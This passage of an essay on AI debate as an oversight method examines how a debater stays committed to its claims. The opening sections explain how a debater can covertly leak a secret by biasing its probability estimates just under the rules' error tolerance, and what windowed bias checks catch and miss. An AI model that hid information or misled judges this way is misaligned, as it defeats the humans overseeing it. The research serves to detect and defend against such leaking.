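An obfuscated argument leads the judge to a false conclusion, but a debater can also cause harm when the verdict is right and every statement is accurate enough to pass inspection. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that subtly suggests the cause was neglected maintenance, even though nobody asked about the cause. If the judge questions saved copies of the debater about the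 evidence, they will confirm it, because it is true.

Holland and colleagues study this in the version of debate that uses copies to toss coins, where the cross-examiner can stop the debate to dispute any probability the first debater states. An honest debater estimates each probability from a sample, so the rules have to allow for small errors. A debater with a secret can use that allowance by adding a small amount Δ to every estimate if the secret is "yes" and subtracting Δ if it is "no".

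The safe size of Δ depends on K, the conclusion's sensitivity to small errors in the probabilities. If Δ is below about 1/(2,400K), an honest cross-examiner will almost never stop the debate. The debater's chance of winning then stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the underlying computation gives a "yes". When K is 1, the debater can therefore shift each probability by about 0.04 percentage points with almost no risk that an honest cross-examiner will stop the debate.

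One shift tells the reader practically nothing, but the shifts add up. After T rounds, they have changed the expected number of "yes" results by ΔT, while chance variation in that number grows only with the square root of T. The signal gradually stands out from the noise. Holland and colleagues measure disclosure in bits, where learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth one bit. If h is the reader's initial uncertainty about the secret, they prove that disclosure is at least proportional to:

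h × min(1, Δ²T)

Doubling the number of rounds doubles this bound, and doubling the bias quadruples it, until the bound levels off. The proof requires every probability to be between 1% and 99%, because a bias is harder to hide when a result is nearly certain.

With K equal to 1 and the largest safe bias, Δ²T takes almost six million rounds to reach 1. The theorem gives a minimum for the leak, so the real leak could be larger, but it doesn't show that a short debate of this kind would reveal much. Debaters who write in English have much more freedom, though, because they can choose which facts to mention and how to describe and order them.

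A simpler example in the same paper needs no tolerance for error. A program has to find any marked entry in a long list. It searches the first half slightly more often if its secret is 0, and the second half slightly more often if its secret is 1. Every entry it returns is correct, so a judge who checks only whether the entry is marked will never notice that its position reveals something about the secret.

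### Looking for a persistent lean

Holland and colleagues' remedy is to let the cross-examiner challenge a pattern of errors as well as a single estimate. The cross-examiner can add up the debater's errors over the last W rounds, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Honest sampling errors tend to cancel out in this sum, so a constant bias stands out. The check can catch a bias as small as about 1/(150K√W), so a longer window reveals smaller biases.

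A window of 256 rounds is long enough to detect the largest bias that was safe under the original rules. In Holland and colleagues' theorem, a debater with a detectable bias wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased debater with a correct claim wins at least 3 times in 5. Detecting a bias half as large takes a window four times as long.

When the cross-examiner challenges a pattern, the judge has to estimate the correct probability for every round in the window. With the paper's constants and K equal to 1, a 256-round window needs about 11 billion samples, more than 500 times as many as a dispute over one estimate. If every round involved a human judgement, each sample would be a separate human rating.

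The check also looks for bias in one direction. A debater could raise some estimates and lower others in a pattern that only the intended reader knows, and the check would miss this because the errors would average out. Holland and colleagues accept that their check limits one way of leaking information and doesn't make the transcript confidential.

A more general defence would stop the debater from choosing between equally good answers to serve its own purposes. AISI lists this as an open problem called "unexploitable search". One idea is to accept only answers whose text produces a particular hash, a short code calculated from the text, which would rule out most answers regardless of their content. But a model could reword its chosen answer until the hash matched, so the restriction would have to apply to the answer's substance instead of its wording.

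## Whether being held to a claim amounts to asserting it

Cross-examination enforces consistency, but a speaker who asserts a claim must also defend it or withdraw it. Whether a debater has taken on a similar obligation depends on what commitment is and whether a speaker can become committed without meaning to.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) sorts philosophers' accounts of assertion into six kinds. One kind explains assertion as expressing a belief, so AI debaters could assert claims only if they had beliefs. Another, the commitment view, explains assertion by the commitment it creates. *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility* credits C. S. Peirce with an early version, on which anyone who asserts a proposition takes responsibility for its truth. The commitment view suits AI debaters better because it explains assertion by what others may then demand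 of the speaker.

### Commitment as a public standing

In his book *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin treated argument as a game with rules, which he called a dialectical system. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his definition of such a system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues". Each player has a commitment store, which teaching notes from McMaster University describe as a record of the player's commitments that the rules update at every turn. The player's private beliefs don't matter. In one of Hamblin's games, a player can remove statement S from her store by saying "No commitment S". If her store contains both S and its opposite, the other player can say "Resolve S", and she must withdraw one of them. Under the 2020 debate rules, the same contradiction could lose her the whole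 debate.

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe built on Hamblin's work in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), and Krabbe summarises and extends their account in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999). They distinguish assertions from mere concessions. Suppose Peter asserts that the fine skating weather will hold. When Olga asks why, he has to defend the claim because he asserted it. He asks whether she agrees that the almanac is right, and she says yes. He can now use the almanac in his argument, but he can't demand her reasons for trusting it, because she only conceded the point.

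Robert Brandom describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarizes his view, speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements, an entitlement being the right to make a claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that a speaker who claims more than she is entitled to can do damage, because listeners may use the claim as a premise in their own reasoning. A speaker is also committed to whatever follows from her claim. In an example from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), someone who says that Paris is the capital of France can't go on to deny that Paris is in France.

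John MacFarlane (2005), in *Making sense of relative truth*, distinguishes the context in which someone uses a sentence from the context, possibly later, in which someone assesses it. He uses this distinction to argue that the truth of some claims depends on who is assessing them, but it is useful for ordinary claims too. His later work includes a rule about retraction, which Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) cite in *Honest but Wrong*: a speaker must retract an earlier assertion if its content is not true as assessed from her current context.

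None of these philosophers was writing about debate between AI systems, so matching their ideas to the 2020 rules is a matter of inference. Most of the parts have a counterpart:

| What the theories describe | What plays that part in debate | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A store of each speaker's commitments | The transcript, plus the answers that saved copies tend to give about it | Most of those answers stay unwritten until somebody asks |
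| A challenge | An objection, or a question to a copy | A copy may explain what a claim meant without giving any reason for it |
| A duty to give reasons | The next round, in which a debater has to support its side of the dispute | Only one disputed point gets another round |
| Retraction | Conceding an objection | The opponent has to object first |
| A sanction | Losing the judge's verdict | The judge may overlook the contradiction |

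A store that contained only sentences would not stop the iceberg trick, because the dishonest debater never retracts any of them. Krabbe makes a similar point about human arguments, where keeping score settles whether someone said something, but it is harder to deal with a speaker who keeps changing the commitments the other side was relying on. With cross-examination, the store also covers what a debater meant by what it wrote.

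On these accounts, there is a good case that cross-examined debaters undertake commitments. A debater that writes "the iceberg's displacement increases" gives its opponent the right to object. It has to support the claim if the debate turns to it, and it can lose if a copy of it explains the claim in a way that ruins the defence. An ordinary chatbot can drop a claim without consequence when a user questions it. The debater doesn't have to believe the claim to be committed to it.

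*Asymmetric Communication* argues that language models cause people to keep score but don't keep score themselves, because scorekeeping requires a practice in which speakers hold each other accountable. That seems right about most conversations with a chatbot. But in cross-examination, each debater has to track its opponent's claims, question its opponent about them and point out contradictions, knowing that its opponent can do the same. A debater may do this only to win, but many lawyers also do it only for that reason.

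### Arguing for an assigned side

Debaters often don't choose what they argue for. If an operator tells a model to argue that the water spills over, it seems odd to say that the model has asserted this, just as nobody thinks an actor who confesses to murder in a play has really confessed.

Medieval logicians had a kind of disputation, the *obligatio*, in which a speaker deliberately took on a position he didn't hold. Hamblin included it among his dialogue games. In the best-known version, an opponent puts forward a statement, usually false, and the respondent agrees to uphold it. The opponent then proposes further statements, and the respondent must grant any that follow from what he has already accepted, deny any that conflict with it, and answer the rest according to the facts. He fails if he contradicts himself before time is called, after which he is no longer bound by the position.

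Suppose a respondent in Oxford, who is not a bishop, agrees to uphold "You are in Rome". The opponent proposes "Either you are not in Rome or you are a bishop". The respondent has to grant this, because it is true (he isn't in Rome) and it neither follows from nor conflicts with the claim he agreed to uphold. The opponent then proposes "You are a bishop". This now follows from what he has accepted, so he has to grant it too. If the opponent had proposed it first, he would have denied it as false.

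Those are roughly the rules that Walter Burley set out in the early fourteenth century. A few decades later, Roger Swyneshed had the respondent compare each proposal only with the original position. The order of the questions then makes no difference, but the answers can conflict. Saved copies are like Swyneshed's respondent, because each answers from the same starting point without knowing what the others have said. A single copy that takes a series of follow-up questions is more like Burley's respondent. However, Swyneshed didn't count conflicting answers as a failure, whereas a debater's opponent looks for them.

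By Walton and Krabbe's test, the respondent in an *obligatio* only makes concessions, because nobody may ask him for evidence that he is in Rome. A debater, however, has to give reasons, and it usually chooses them itself. The operator assigned the conclusion that the water spills over, but the debater came up with the sentence about the iceberg's displacement. The best reply to the objection is therefore to treat the assigned answer as the position in an *obligatio* and its supporting claims as the debater's own.

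Similarly, a lawyer argues for whoever hires her, but as Icard and colleagues note, the American Bar Association's rules still require her to correct a false statement of material fact or law that she has made to a court. Debate judges also assume that one side is honest, so unlike a theater audience, they have reason to take seriously the possibility that each statement is true.

The reply is weaker when the assigned answer is false. Any argument for a false conclusion must contain a false claim or a bad inference, so the debater can choose where to put the mistake but can't avoid making one.

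Researchers can also let a model choose its side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions and language models as judges. In their "open" debates, one debater defended the answer it would have given if asked directly. Its opponent had to defend the other answer, so the objection about assigned sides applies only to the opponent.

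Kenton and colleagues also ran an open version of consultancy, in which the consultant chose its answer and faced no opponent. The judge found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen correctly, but much better when it had chosen wrongly. Knowing that a speaker picked its own side is therefore little help to a judge who can't check the answer. An opponent's challenge helped more, which gives some support to the view that a claim's value depends on what others can do in response to it.

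### Rules the speaker never accepted

A person who joins a debating society accepts its rules, but a model never agreed to be cross-examined. Perhaps the rules merely treat it as committed to its claims, as if it had consented.

Hamblin's stores work this way for everyone, though. The rules add a player's statement to her store whatever she intended. Krabbe adds that what any kind of commitment amounts to depends on the whole set of rules. People also acquire the duties that go with assertion by growing up among speakers, without ever agreeing to them. A speaker does control which moves to make. A debater can claim less, concede a point, or decline to affirm a claim it would rather not defend. If training taught it to write "the ice" instead of "the iceberg" because the vaguer phrase is risky, it would have learned to adjust what it commits itself to.

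This may set the standard too low. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker can assert only if the agents it deals with can sanction it. According to Williams and Bayne (2024) in *Chatting with Bots*, this requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

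Cross-examination helps a debater meet the same two conditions. The opponent and the judge follow its claims closely, and training on verdicts can make the model sensitive to being caught. But a lost debate changes the model's weights much as the button changes the thermometer, and neither change shows that anything bad has happened to the system. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, before losing credibility could be bad for it, and no debate rule can give a system either property.

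Butlin and Viebahn also require that the system's outputs have a descriptive function. They think models fine-tuned for correctness may meet this requirement. Debate training instead rewards winning over the judge, so whether debaters meet it seems to depend on whether true claims reliably win. If they do, it is reasonable to say that the debater's statements have the function of describing the world, but if tricks win, their function is to persuade.

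Williams and Bayne respond to Butlin and Viebahn by treating assertion as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today meets some of the requirements for assertion, so they call her a proto-asserter, and they put chatbots in the same category. A thermometer doesn't qualify, partly because it can't defend or explain its readings. An AI debater under cross-examination has to do both and can lose for doing them badly. By this measure, cross-examination brings a model somewhat closer to full assertion, although it doesn't help settle the question of the model's interests.

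*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) also provides some evidence about whether models keep track of what they owe and to whom. In its tests, a model made a promise in a simulated workplace chat, and only the person who received the promise had the standing to release the model from it. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released the model. Larger models, and models that reasoned first, dropped a promise on anyone's direct word. Nearly all of them resumed it when a bystander told them to.

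The messages were scripted and concerned promises, so they are only indirect evidence about assertion. But the models seem to have followed instructions about the commitment more than they recognised an obligation to a particular person. The objection is therefore partly right about current models. Opponents and judges can hold them to a commitment, but the models show little sign of acknowledging it as one.

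### Taking a claim back

Krabbe says that a person who never retracts anything, even when faced with cogent arguments, is hardly a reasonable partner in discussion. A saved copy of the debater seems to be such a partner, because it will keep giving the answer it would have given in round two, however much the debater has learned since.

Icard and colleagues show why being able to retract a claim matters for honest speakers. In their example, a legal assistant relies on an outdated rule and tells a client that she has 30 days to appeal, then learns that the client has only 15. They prove that a duty to say only what one believes at the time never requires the assistant to correct the mistake, because the statement was honest when it was made. So they add a second duty, not to let the listener keep believing what the speaker no longer believes. This duty applies even after the appeal period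 has run out, when a correction can no longer prevent harm.

Suppose an honest debater writes that a study followed 60 students, then learns from its opponent's objection that there were 50. The debater now answers 50, but copies of it saved in round two still answer 60. The opponent can show the judge an apparent contradiction, although neither statement is a lie by the definitions of Icard and colleagues. A judge who treats any proven inconsistency as fatal would punish the debater for correcting its mistake, as an honest speaker should.

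Separating meaning from truth removes much of this conflict. On MacFarlane's account, the context in which someone uses a sentence helps to determine which proposition it expresses. The rule about retraction then applies to that proposition, and depends on whether it is true in light of the speaker's present situation. "Did you count students who dropped out?" is a question about what the debater meant, so learning the right number later doesn't change the answer. The debater should be free to change its answer to "Were there 60 students?", because that question is about the facts. A copy can therefore hold a debater to its earlier meaning and still leave it free to say that the claim was wrong. The problem is more serious in Google DeepMind's version of cross-examination, where the questions are about whether a proposition is true.

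Conceding an objection has some of the effect of a retraction, because the debater stops defending the point. But the concession doesn't show that the debater has changed its mind. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume they would probably have accepted a conceded objection if the debaters had argued it out, but were fairly sure this instruction was wrong. A debater has reason to challenge an objection only if it is more likely to win that dispute than to win after conceding. If it expects to win 60% of the time by challenging and 70% by conceding, it should concede, even if it thinks the objection is mistaken. In Walton and Krabbe's terms, it lets the other side use the objection without asserting that the objection is correct.

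A human speaker can also replace a bad reason. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter says that, according to John, the almanac predicts fine skating weather. When Olga asks why the almanac should be trusted, Peter drops it and cites some weather reports instead. He keeps his claim about the weather, but John's word no longer matters because it supported the claim only through the almanac. Walton and Krabbe make this a rule, under which a speaker who withdraws one reason also withdraws any others that worked only in combination with it, but keeps independent evidence.

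The same rule could let debaters retract claims without allowing the iceberg trick again. A debater could withdraw a claim at any time by adding a notice to the transcript, and its opponent could no longer present a copy's support for that claim as a contradiction. But the debater would also lose every step that relied on the claim. Suppose a copy says that "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, and the dishonest debater then withdraws the claim that the iceberg's displacement increases. The debater also loses its argument that the water spills over, which depended on that claim. The honest debater who corrected 60 students to 50 loses only the steps that depended on there being 60.

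Debaters might still waste the judge's time by making claims and withdrawing them, so Krabbe recommends a small penalty for retraction. In his system, a speaker also loses that part of the dialogue if she gives up the claim she set out to defend, just as a debater loses if it abandons its answer.

### Whose answer a copy gives

A copy of the debater gave the answer that the opponent quotes, and the operator then discarded that copy. The debater that wins or loses never gave that answer. People aren't usually committed to what someone else says, however similar that person is to them.

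A person can be responsible for what someone else says if the other person speaks for them. Williams and Bayne discuss the philosopher Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. They also report Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between two kinds of proxy. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on another person's words, while one with more freedom to interpret makes her own claims about what that person believes and can get them wrong.

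A copy that explains what "the iceberg" meant looks like the second kind of proxy, since nobody gave it a script. But under Barnes's definition it can't misreport the debater's meaning, so its answer settles what the debater meant. No human spokesperson has that authority, and the copy gets it from the rules, because the debater never appointed it.

Some philosophers would say the speaker is the company that runs the debater, rather than the debater or the copy. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* notes that most researchers on the subject assign responsibility for a chatbot's speech to its owners, but argues that people can't make sense of talking to a chatbot without holding the chatbot itself responsible. Debate gives a separate reason to doubt that the owner is the speaker. The same company runs both sides, so it would be asserting both that the water spills over and that it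 doesn't. The same problem applies to the model's weights, which also produce both sides. Only the debater, meaning one side of one debate, can have a consistent set of commitments, and Hamblin's games also assign commitment stores this way.

If the debater is one side of one debate, its copy can reasonably speak for it. The copy and the current debater both continue from the same moment in round two, and both inherit what that side had said by then. MacFarlane distinguishes the act of asserting from what a speaker asserts. He keeps an old sticky note that reads "I'll be back in a minute", and each time he puts it on his office door, he makes a new announcement with the same note. Similarly, answering the question is the copy's own act, but the copy is explaining a statement that the current debater is also committed to. By quoting the copy, the opponent holds the debater to that earlier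 statement.

This reply covers a copy's explanations, but not its new statements. Suppose the opponent asks a copy whether warm water is less dense than cold, which nobody had mentioned by round two. The current debater hasn't said anything about it and has inherited no statement that the answer could explain. Walton and Krabbe's category of "dark-side commitments" comes close. Others can only infer these from a person's background or behaviour, including what she has said elsewhere, and she may not be aware of them herself. In one dialogue, Peter reminds Olga that she has always trusted the almanac completely. She admits it and can't take it back for the rest of the conversation.

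Cross-examination lacks a step like Olga's admission. The operator could add one by showing the current debater what its copies said and asking whether it agrees. If it does, it has made the claim itself, and its opponent can hold it to that claim in the usual way. If it doesn't, the judge learns that its answer differs from what it would have said earlier. The debater may be evading the question, or it may have learned something since, but it has not asserted two incompatible things.
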